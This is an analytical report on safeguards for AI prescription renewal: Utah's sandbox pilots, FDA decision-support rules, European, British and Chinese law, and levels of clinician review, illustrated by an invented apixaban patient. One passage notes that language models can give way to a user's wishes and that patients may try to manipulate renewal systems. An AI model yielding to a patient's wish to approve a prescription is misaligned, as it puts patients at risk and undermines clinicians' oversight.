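# Safeguards for AI-Assisted Prescribing: Clinician Review, Audit, Monitoring and Disclosure

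## How AI enters a prescription, and what can go wrong

AI-assisted prescribing is the use of software that learns from data or generates text to advise on, draft, renew or issue a prescription. It ranges from a clinician typing a drug question into a chatbot to a program sending an order to a pharmacy before any clinician has read it. The US state of Utah has agreed to let a few companies work in stages towards sending orders without prior clinician review. It is using a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator sets aside a rule for one participant for a limited time and under supervision.

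Safeguards against patient harm from AI prescribing software include licensing law, clinician review, limits on which drugs the software may handle, audits and, after something has gone wrong, liability. They act at different times and suit different mistakes. Understanding how prescribing works without AI helps show which mistakes each safeguard could catch.

### From request to dispensing

A first prescription starts with a patient's complaint. The clinician, usually a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant, takes a history, examines the patient, perhaps orders tests, and settles on a diagnosis. The clinician then chooses a drug, its dose, and how often and how long to take it, and checks these choices against the patient's allergies, other medicines, and kidney and liver function. The clinician signs the order and sends it to a pharmacy. A pharmacist compares it with the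 pharmacy's records for the patient, looks for an unusual dose or an interaction with another medicine, contacts the prescriber if something seems wrong, and hands over the drug with instructions.

The patient information available to prescribers varies considerably. A May 2026 memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the state body that runs the sandbox, compares two sources. The electronic health record at the patient's own practice may hold laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses, allergies and hospital discharge notes. Surescripts, a network many clinicians use to look up medication histories, provides a record of what pharmacies have dispensed. That record may still show a drug as current after a hospital has stopped it.

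A renewal is a new authorisation to continue a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed, with no change of drug or dose. (Utah's documents often call this a refill, which in stricter usage means a further supply under an authorisation that has not yet run out.) The diagnosis and the choice of drug are settled, so the remaining question is whether the medicine still suits the patient. Answering it sometimes takes a minute, but the American College of Physicians, in a letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board, explains that it can take much longer because the answer may depend on new symptoms, laboratory monitoring, other illnesses, interactions, side effects, and whether the patient has been taking the drug at all. A renewal request may also be when somebody notices that a condition is getting worse.

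Ordinary practice often falls short of that. The Utah office describes primary care renewals as a queue that a covering clinician works through with limited attention to recent tests or vital signs, though it concedes that there are no precise national data on how thorough these reviews are. In most US states, a pharmacist who cannot reach the prescriber may continue a long-term medicine based on the dispensing history alone. Utah allows this for up to 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed, but not for controlled drugs, which the law restricts because of their potential for abuse.

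An AI renewal can be judged against the careful review described in the physicians' letter or the hurried review that happens in the queue. The Utah office argues from the hurried standard that requiring the AI to always have the full health record would demand more of it than several conventional channels deliver. That is a fair point about consistency, but the same memorandum also contains the best reply to it. An emergency doctor or local pharmacist sees the patient in person, which makes up for some of the missing records, and old test results and trends matter most in long-term illness. The renewal pilots are for long-term illness, and a text interview with software includes no physical examination.

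Pharmacists have a part in renewals well before the final check. David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, points out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that many patients learn they have run out of refills only when the pharmacy tells them, and that the pharmacy may then follow up with the prescriber. Pharmacists also know every medicine they dispense to the patient, Nau says, and can take a blood pressure on the spot. Their dispensing records don't cover what the patient buys off a supermarket shelf.

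### Five degrees of AI involvement

Software can enter this sequence at several depths, and the clinician's job changes with each.

1. A rule-based warning. The software compares an order with stored rules and raises an alert, for instance when two drugs interact. Nothing in this needs to learn from data, so on a strict reading it is not AI, but newer systems build it in. Doctronic, a company whose AI handles renewals in Utah, runs prescriptions through a database of drug interactions, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026).
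2. A recommendation. The software suggests an answer and the clinician writes the order. Zach Boyd, who directs the Utah office, names OpenEvidence in a slide presentation as a tool that already gives clinicians evidence-based answers at the point of care. How well such an answer fits the patient depends on how fully the clinician has described the case.
3. A draft that a clinician signs. The AI gathers the information and proposes the prescription, and a clinician checks it before it reaches the pharmacy. This check is prior review. Doctronic's pilot opened this way: about three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation.
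4. A prescription that the AI sends and a clinician reviews afterwards, which is retrospective review. Nolla Health's app scores acne from a scan of the face and picks a cream or gel. It opened in Utah on October 5, 2026. A physician checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance. For the next 400, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) explains, the AI will send them and a physician will read them weekly.
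5. A prescription that the AI sends while clinicians check only a fraction, usually after the event. This is sampled review. In the last phase that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Clinical decision support covers both warnings and recommendations if they concern a specific patient and go to a clinician. Published accounts suggest that sending prescriptions before a clinician reviews them has so far been authorised more than practised. Nolla had been open for a month when HealthDay described its later stages, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic was still in its first phase after the state published five months of results in May 2026.

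The name on a prescription does not show how closely the physician was involved. Every refill in the Utah pilots carries a licensed physician's name, but according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the physician approves it either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. The named physician may therefore have read the case that morning or only approved a set of rules months earlier.

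Each degree also fails in its own way. A clinician who signs drafts all day may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking. With retrospective review, the clinician may assess the case correctly but too late, because the patient is already taking the medicine. If clinicians review a random sample of 5–10% of renewals, the other 90–95% go unread, so the sample can reveal a pattern of mistakes but will probably miss any single one.

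### Kinds of error, and how often people make them

*Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors*, a systematic review of outpatient care, includes 19 studies that sorted prescribing errors by type. Of these, 16 counted wrong doses or strengths and 11 counted wrong or unsuitable drugs. The review also lists wrong duration, wrong frequency, drug interactions and contraindications (conditions in which a patient should not take the drug). An AI could make any of these errors. For example, Doctronic's system reads the drug and dose from a photograph of the patient's label or pill bottle, then checks Surescripts for a more recent prescription. If the system misread the label and the check did not catch the mistake, the prescription would have the wrong drug or dose.

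Because a renewal copies an earlier order, its typical errors are less visible. One is a missed interaction with something the patient has started since. Another is a decision made without knowing of a new pregnancy, a recent diagnosis or a falling test result that would have changed it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, in the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, reviewing physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in 9% of the cases where the AI had recommended renewal. A third error is treating a request as routine when it should have prompted an examination, which can happen even when the drug, the dose and the interaction check are all in order.

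Prescribing errors are common, although the measured rate depends heavily on who counts and what they count. *Pharmacologic Stewardship in a Rural Community Pharmacy* provides a useful baseline for everyday prescriptions. It found 145 errors in 1,318 prescriptions, or 10.9% (95% confidence interval 9.2% to 12.7%). Of these, 64 concerned the length of treatment and 56 the strength or daily dose, and most of the dose errors were overdoses.

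Other counts are much higher or lower. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* reports at least one error in 26.1% of 545 children's prescriptions at a single Saudi health centre. *Medication Errors in Saudi Arabian Hospital Settings* summarises work by Alharaibi and colleagues, who screened 315,166 prescriptions at one large hospital and found errors in 1.56%, two-thirds of them harmless. The protocol *Prevalence and types of prescribing errors made by non-medical prescribers* cites earlier reviews of paper-based prescribing, with median error rates from 7% to 32% of medication orders, and notes that definitions differ between studies. Children's doses also leave more room for error than adults' doses, since they usually depend on weight. One in ten is a reasonable working figure for community prescriptions, but it is only a rough estimate.

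It also misses many of the errors that matter for renewals. *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Prescription Error* defines a prescription error as a failure in the writing that puts a wrong instruction on the prescription, and the rural pharmacy's categories (dose, frequency, duration, regimen, and a drug that did not match the diagnosis) fit that definition. A renewal that repeats last year's correct instruction for a patient who has since changed would be counted as error-free. So the rate at which humans make these subtler mistakes is largely unknown, and it may well be high, given the queue.

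Companies and regulators usually publish a different kind of figure for AI, called concordance, which is the share of cases in which the AI and a reviewing clinician reach the same decision. The AI and the clinician can agree and both be wrong. The 9% from Utah is close to the pharmacy's 10.9% only by coincidence, because the Utah figure counts requests for more information by physicians who work for the company, while the pharmacy figure counts faulty instructions.

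### The harm of a late renewal

Patients can be harmed by going without medicines as well as by prescribing errors. Estimates from the medical literature, cited by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, associate non-adherence (patients not taking medicines as prescribed) with about 125,000 deaths and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending a year in the United States. Those estimates cover every reason for not taking a medicine, including cost, side effects and forgetfulness, so only part of the harm comes from renewals that patients could not get. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive that the inability to get a renewal accounts for about 30% of the cost, which would mean some $30 billion a year at the low end. Pavelle has a commercial interest in the 30% figure, and it needs independent support before anyone relies on it.

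AI renewal could affect a large share of prescribing, since renewals make up 80% of medication activity, according to the state's announcement as reported in Healthesystems' *Utah Will Allow AI Prescription Renewal for Chronic Conditions* (2026). About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a new patient there may wait weeks or months for an appointment. For these patients, a safeguard that delays a renewal by two weeks carries its own medical risk. It is less clear whether AI would close the gap. Nau notes that the patient has to start the request, which rules out people without internet access and does little for those who discover at the pharmacy counter that their prescription has lapsed.

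### The apixaban patient

This report uses an invented case to test each safeguard. A 74-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart. She takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting), to lower her risk of a stroke. Her supply is nearly finished and she asks for a renewal. A few weeks ago she began taking over-the-counter ibuprofen for a sore knee. She has not had a kidney test for a year.

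Too little or too much apixaban can harm her. If she runs out, her protection against stroke fades within a day or two. If she has too much in her blood, or combines it with the wrong drug, she may bleed into the gut or brain. Her age adds to the risk, because bleeding becomes more likely and kidneys tend to weaken as people grow older.

Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a class that irritates the stomach lining and hinders the platelets that begin a clot. Taking it with apixaban raises the risk of serious bleeding. She bought the ibuprofen off the shelf, so it appears in no dispensing record. An interaction database would flag the pair immediately if ibuprofen were on her medication list, but it gets there only if someone asks and she thinks a shop-bought painkiller is worth mentioning.

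The kidneys clear part of each dose of apixaban, so if her kidney function has declined, the drug may be building up. Ibuprofen can impair the kidneys, so her year-old result is a poor guide to their present state, though it might be adequate for a patient in whom nothing had changed. The Utah office's proposals for apixaban address these risks by calling for questions about bleeding and newly started NSAIDs before every refill, a physician's attention if any answer is yes, and current laboratory values on file before release.

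Her renewal would look flawless on paper, with the right drug at her usual dose. Approving it as usual would be wrong, but so would refusing it outright, because that could leave her with no anticoagulant. The sensible response is probably for a clinician to speak to her and then prescribe a short supply, advise her to stop the ibuprofen and order a prompt blood test. An AI system would therefore need to escalate her case. Escalation means that the AI, a patient or a pharmacist hands a case to a human clinician.

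The safeguards reach a case like hers at different moments, some before she opens an app and some after she has come to harm.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and medical-device law | Before the software reaches patients | Settles who may prescribe and which software needs a regulator's clearance |
| Limits on scope | Before release, and again at each request | Confine the AI to a formulary (the list of medicines it may handle) and to suitable patients |
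| Disclosure | At the start of the request and on the prescription | Tells the patient and the pharmacist that AI is involved |
| Escalation | During the request or at the pharmacy | Hands the case to a human clinician |
| Prior review | After the AI's decision, before the pharmacy receives it | Lets a clinician stop or change the prescription |
| Retrospective and sampled review | Days or weeks after the prescription goes out | Finds errors in all cases or in a fraction of them |
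| Staged release | Between phases of a rollout | Ties lighter review to results |
| Logs and audits | Logs at every decision, audits at intervals | Keep a record, and check it against a stated standard |
| Post-market monitoring | For as long as the product is in use | Collects and analyses data on performance and harm |
| Liability | After harm | Decides who answers for it and who pays |

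## Who may prescribe, and when software counts as a medical device

Two bodies of law affect whether software may take part in prescribing. Licensing law sets the training and examinations people need before treating patients, and lets a board discipline or remove those who do it badly. Device law requires a manufacturer to show that a product is reasonably safe and effective for a stated purpose, and makes the manufacturer answerable to the regulator afterwards. In the United States, the states license clinicians and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, traces much of the confusion over Utah's pilots to that split.

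An AI that renews prescriptions does work that the law reserves for licensed people, but a company builds and sells it as a product. State and federal officials can each regard it as the other's responsibility.

### Why the law assumes a human prescriber

Under section 503(b) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as LegiPlex's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) summarises it, a pharmacy may dispense certain drugs only on a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law to administer the drug". Congress left the states to decide who that is. They built their licensing statutes around medical school, supervised training and examinations, so legislators had no reason to specify that the applicant must be a person.

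Utah has relaxed its own rules on licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing for its pilots, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note from the law firm Dinsmore. But a state cannot waive the federal rule. Having a physician's name on every Utah renewal may satisfy it. That argument is easy to accept while the physician reads each case. Once the physician has approved only the protocol, the argument depends on treating a set of rules as a prescription for every patient who meets them. Physicians already issue standing orders of this kind, for vaccinations among other things, but a nurse or pharmacist with their own licence usually carries them out.

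A few states have started to put the requirement that clinicians be human into law, mostly by regulating professional titles. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to use terms for an AI product that imply a licensed clinician is providing the care. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that bars nonhumans from using nursing titles. These laws restrict what companies may call their software but mostly don't limit what it may do. They could still create legal problems for Doctronic, which describes itself as "your private and personal AI doctor", according to Public Citizen's *Utah Pilot Program for Medication Renewals with AI Perverts Medical Practice*.

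A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would change the federal rule to let an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner if state law authorises it to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) lists the FDA routes that would qualify: section 510(k), under which the FDA clears a device for its similarity to one already on the market; section 513, which includes a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk; section 515, full approval for high-risk devices; and section 564, emergency authorisation. Since the FDA has authorised no generative AI so far, a developer would struggle to find a similar device, so section 513 looks like the more likely route.

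The bill is far from becoming law. Its sponsor introduced it on January 7, 2025, the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and it was still there in July 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. An earlier bill with the same aim, recorded in the legislation database AGORA, is defunct.

In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Eric Bressman (2026), a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, reads the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly permit what Utah is doing, since there would seem to be no need to amend the Act if AI could already prescribe. He concludes only that the legal picture is "at minimum, unsettled", and he is right not to go further. The full title of U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) presents the amendment as one to "clarify" that AI can qualify, and legislators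 write bills to remove doubt as well as to change rules.

### The FDA's test for decision support

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device by its intended use, so software that a company offers for diagnosing or treating disease is a device unless an exception applies. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress created an exception for clinical decision support software that meets four conditions. Software must meet all four to be exempt, and if it does, its maker does not need the FDA's permission to sell it.

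FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the statutory conditions, but the guidance binds neither the agency nor companies. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, makes a small correction to one issued on January 6, which replaced guidance from 2022. Critics of the 2022 text, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA did not ask for public comment before replacing that text. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of this size.

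1. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor. The FDA reads "medical image" broadly enough to include a picture that someone took for another reason, if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. It reads "pattern" as repeated measurements, such as the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

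2. The software must work with medical information about a patient, or with other medical information such as guidelines and published studies. The FDA has in mind the sort of thing clinicians tell each other or their patients: symptoms, discharge summaries, a single blood glucose result. Almost everything a renewal depends on, including the dispensing history and the latest kidney test, fits this description.

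3. The software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, whom the FDA defines as an individual with a licence, registration or certificate to deliver care. It must not replace or direct that person's judgement. A list of treatment options passes, and so does a ranked list. A single specific instruction does not. The guidance makes a practical concession, though: where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, given the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

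4. The professional must be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers state in plain language what information the software uses, how they built and validated it, and what is missing for this particular patient. Software for urgent decisions fails, because the clinician has no time for such a review.

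The concession on single recommendations is weaker than an exemption, because such software is still legally a device and the FDA has only announced that it will not enforce device rules against it. A later administration could withdraw the concession by revising the guidance, without going to Congress. The statute also lets the government bring exempt software back under device law, after notice and a comment period, if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

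The independent-review condition is the hardest one for generative AI to meet. The FDA gives the example of software that ranks depression treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. This software is a device because the developer does not supply the full study reports or show which studies best matched the patient, even though the doctor knows which patient details the software used and has time to think. A chatbot that gives a fluent explanation seems even less likely to meet the condition, since nobody can be sure that the explanation describes how it reached its answer.

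However, the condition depends on what the developer intends and provides, so the software's legal status does not change if a clinician never opens the supporting material. The FDA discusses automation bias and treats it as a reason for the condition. The work it cites on the subject is a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support.

### A warning, a draft and a renewal

The 74-year-old woman on apixaban has started ibuprofen for her knee. If the ibuprofen is on her medication list, the software can warn her doctor about the combination. The FDA lists drug interaction notices to clinicians as an example of software that is not a device, provided the doctor can check the source, such as the drug's current approved labelling. Another of its examples is software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium falls.

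If the company shows the same ibuprofen warning to the patient, the software counts as a device. The FDA treats decision support for patients and caregivers as a device, whatever the advice, although under its other policies it may choose not to enforce the rules against low-risk products. The code and database can be identical in both cases, but a patient has no professional training with which to question the warning.

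Software that gives the doctor a menu of standard orders to choose from is not a device. Software that drafts an order for one drug at one dose, for the doctor to sign, produces a specific output, so it normally fails the condition on recommendations. It may still qualify for the concession if nothing else would be clinically appropriate. For a patient in whom nothing has changed, "continue at the current dose" may well be the only sensible proposal. But the doctor treating the woman on ibuprofen might give a short supply, stop the ibuprofen or order a blood test first, and a bare "renew" leaves out these options, which the doctor should be weighing. The legal status of a drafting tool can therefore depend on how often its cases have a single answer, which a developer can't know in advance for every patient.

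An AI that sends the renewal itself is by far the clearest of the three cases. Its decision goes straight to the pharmacy, so it makes no recommendation to a health care professional, and no one reviews the basis for the decision beforehand. On the FDA's published reading, it falls outside the exception and is a device. Bressman reaches the same conclusion from the same documents.

Under Utah's staged approach, a company can describe its system as a drafting tool while a physician authorises every request. That description no longer fits once prior review ends, even if the code is unchanged. It is incomplete even in the opening phase, because Doctronic's AI interviews patients directly and sorts requests into those it can handle and those it passes on. When a product combines device and non-device functions, the FDA assesses the device functions.

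Nolla's acne app has a separate problem because it picks a treatment from a scan of the patient's face. Software that analyses a medical image is a device, even if physicians review the result. Doctronic also reads a photograph, of the pill bottle or its label. Read literally, the FDA's broad definition of a medical image might cover this too. But the FDA's examples are pictures of the body, or of tissue and fluid taken from it, and it would be strange for reading a label to count.

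### What the FDA has said about Utah

In April 2026 Bressman noted that the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot. In July a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety at the centre of its decisions. That statement neither permits nor forbids what Doctronic is doing.

Doctronic says its AI is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," said Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder. The FDA's concession for single recommendations is public and has stated limits, so a developer can design a product to stay within them. No such document covers autonomous renewal, so the FDA's silence gives Doctronic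 less protection, and the agency could change its mind at any time.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it sorts software on two scales: how autonomous the software is, from giving information to acting on its own, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output are. A system that renews apixaban without prior review would rank high on both scales. A system that renews only a mild skin cream would be just as autonomous, but its mistakes would matter less. A company could therefore lower its regulatory risk by removing higher-risk drugs from its formulary.

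The paper acknowledges that some generative AI in health care may not be a device but does not say which, and that is the question that matters most for Utah. Covington adds that the paper does not match its two scales to the existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices. The paper also discusses agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own, but does not propose separate rules for them. That discussion bears directly on the pilot because *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, describes Doctronic's system as an autonomous AI agent.

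The FDA also asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored it closely afterwards. Utah has taken a similar approach. If the FDA adopted this approach nationally, the dispute over Utah would shift from whether the state should have waited for evidence to whether its monitoring is good enough.

None of this is policy yet. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that accompanies the paper, the FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and declines to say whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Comments closed on October 19, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds. Formal policy could take months or years. The FDA issued its first discussion paper on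 AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years after that.

Bressman's argument for acting sooner is partly legal and partly about the lack of evidence. He told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch and had mostly taken the company's word. The only publication about Doctronic's technology at that point was a paper by the company's own scientists, not independently reviewed, on 500 telehealth consultations. The AI's diagnoses matched those of human doctors 80% of the time. Because the paper concerned diagnosis, it can't show whether the system refuses renewals when it should.

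There is also a reasonable case for restraint. Renewing a stable medicine is less risky than diagnosing disease, as Bressman concedes, and patients who cannot get a renewal also come to harm. National guidance could take years. But the FDA has options between approving a product and shutting down a pilot. It could state publicly that autonomous renewal is a device function and set out the evidence it expects, so that companies in every state would know what it requires.

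### Europe, the United Kingdom and China

European law regulates more prescribing software as medical devices than American law does. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in Snitem that software that uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. Interaction-warning software that the FDA exempts is therefore a device in Europe, even though a doctor reads the warnings.

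The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices by risk. Its Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The software moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An AI that renews anticoagulants would probably belong above class IIa. An independent body has to assess any product in class IIa or higher before it goes on sale.

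That assessment also matters under the EU AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent assessment. High-risk systems need human oversight, logging and monitoring, but these requirements did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. Neither the Act nor device law makes software a prescriber. EU rules on cross-border care define a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession, and each member state decides which professions qualify.

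The United Kingdom also regulates prescribing and medical software separately. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 list the professionals who may prescribe, including doctors, dentists and some nurses and pharmacists. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which in Great Britain still follow older European directives. Those directives put much decision-support software in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer certifies its own product. The MHRA has planned for some years to move more software into higher classes.

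China is more explicit than any of them about the practice it wants to prevent. Its 2022 rules on online medical care require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally, and they forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically or to stand in for the doctor in a consultation. The rule is easy to apply to a system that sends orders by itself, but harder to apply when a doctor signs a hundred AI drafts in an hour, because the doctor has formally written each prescription.

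### Product, practitioner or both

Whether an AI that renews prescriptions is classified as a product or a practitioner determines which checks apply before it reaches patients.

If the software is a product, the safeguards are those of device law: a defined purpose, evidence before sale, control over changes, and a manufacturer responsible for the result. Control over changes matters more than usual here, because many companies build on a general-purpose model that another firm owns and updates. A prescription renewal service might pass every test, then behave differently a month later because its supplier released a new version of the model. The FDA's position is that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device whatever model it uses, and Covington notes that the agency has asked how manufacturers would detect and respond to model updates.

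Bressman doubts that device law is sufficient on its own. It suits software with a narrow task, such as reading one type of scan, where testers can measure performance on a finite set of cases. A generative model may interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and counsel patients, which makes it more like a clinician than a pacemaker. This objection applies more strongly to a general "AI doctor" than to a system that can only renew, refuse or escalate prescriptions for a fixed list of drugs, since testers could give such a system thousands of prepared cases, including many like the woman with the ibuprofen. Those cases would be most likely to miss problems in the conversation with the patient, which is open-ended.

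If the AI is a practitioner, it needs something like a licence. Bressman and his colleagues propose one, with entry standards followed by continuing surveillance. They would not rely on written examinations, since models can now pass those while still inventing facts, giving way to a user's wishes or answering the same question differently on different days. Giving way is a particular danger in renewals because nearly every patient who requests one wants it approved. Physician groups have also raised the possibility that people with substance use disorders will try to manipulate the system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

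A national body would have to set the standards. Bressman draws a comparison with American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report showed how widely medical schools varied in quality and prompted reform. States still issue medical licences, but they rely on common requirements that national organisations oversee. Bills in Iowa, Idaho and other states would also license AI medical services, but without waiting for such a standard. Many of them follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI and whose founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir. A state that copied the template could have to judge a company's evidence on its own, without a shared examination.

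Adam Meier, who directs health policy at Cicero, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' and other health workers' fears for their income. Doctors do have an economic interest in who may prescribe, but that doesn't answer their clinical objection. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their history or situation has often changed. Smith also said that he and his colleagues learned of the Doctronic programme from the news. This complicates the argument that the programme belongs to the state-regulated practice of medicine, because the body that normally judges fitness to practise had no part in the decision to launch it.

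The licensing system for human clinicians would also need adapting for AI. A flaw in a model recurs in every similar case, wherever the company operates, whereas a careless doctor harms their own patients. Suspending the model's licence would stop the flaw everywhere at once, which no medical board can do with human error. It would also cut off everyone who relied on the service for prescription renewals, so a licensing board would first need a plan to transfer those patients to human clinicians.

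The FDA regulates products, but its discussion paper moves some way towards the practitioner view. It raises the idea of a competency-based approach to evaluation (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), which *FDA Opens Public Comment on Generative AI Medical Device Regulation* (Vaibhavi M., 2026) traces to how physicians are trained and assessed. Some lawyers question whether the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. If it does not, a competency test would need either new legislation or the cooperation of the states.

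For now, Utah has relaxed its licensing rules for the pilots, and the FDA has not applied its device rules to them. The conditions in the state's agreement with each company therefore have to provide the safeguards that both sets of rules normally would.

H.R. 238 takes the opposite approach and treats the AI as both a prescriber and a medical device. A company would need federal clearance for the product and state permission for it to prescribe. Utah could not go ahead without the FDA, and a cleared product still could not lawfully prescribe in a state that had not authorised it. That would close the gap, though companies would face two regulators that work differently. Updates would cause friction early on. A physician who learns a new guideline keeps the same licence, but a manufacturer that changes its model may need a new clearance. In the meantime, a state would have to decide whether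 its permission covered the new version.

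## What counts as clinician review

Utah officials rely on physician review of the AI's decisions more than on any other condition in the state's agreements. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires reassessment and a clinical decision, and that patients who are not reassessed may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) bases the refusal on the fact that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision, "ensuring the program is already operating safely at the standard of care". Whether this review answers the board's objection depends on what the physician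 does during it.

Clinician review, in the full sense, means that a licensed clinician examines an individual patient's case with the facts needed to judge it, forms their own view of the prescription, and can approve, change or refuse it before it reaches the pharmacy. Several other arrangements are also called clinician review or produce the same paperwork.

A signature records who authorised a prescription, but not how they reviewed it. A physician can sign the 74-year-old woman's apixaban order after reading her answers and looking for a recent kidney test, or by ticking one box for forty patients.

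A right to override is the power to stop or reverse the AI's decision, but it protects the patient only if somebody opens her case and uses it. A physician can have this right over a thousand renewals without reading any of them.

Supervision of a programme deals with rules and totals. The supervising physician approves the formulary and the interview questions and reads the monthly figures, and may do all of this conscientiously without learning that this woman exists. Supervision can catch problems that case-by-case reading misses, such as an interview that never asks any patient about painkillers, but it doesn't establish whether her renewal is right.

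Retrospective review can be as careful as prior review, but patients usually take apixaban twice a day, so a physician who reviews a case a week after treatment starts may find that the patient has already taken 14 doses alongside ibuprofen. Phoning the patient at that point may still prevent a bleed.

### What Article 14 and the professional bodies ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out human oversight for high-risk AI systems, though its requirements do not yet apply. The company that provides a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the institution that uses it. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate,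 to:

1. understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Overseers must be able to do all these things, but Article 14 does not require anyone to read each decision before it takes effect. The one exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows this requirement to be waived for policing and border control. An AI that sends renewals while physicians read a sample might therefore comply, if regulators accept that sampling suits the risk.

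The duty on automation bias is also mild. People can know about the tendency and still show it, and a provider might argue that a page of training material is enough to meet the duty. Using the stop button creates a problem specific to prescribing, because patients then have to wait for their medicines. For the system to stop in a safe state, clinicians would have to take over the pending requests.

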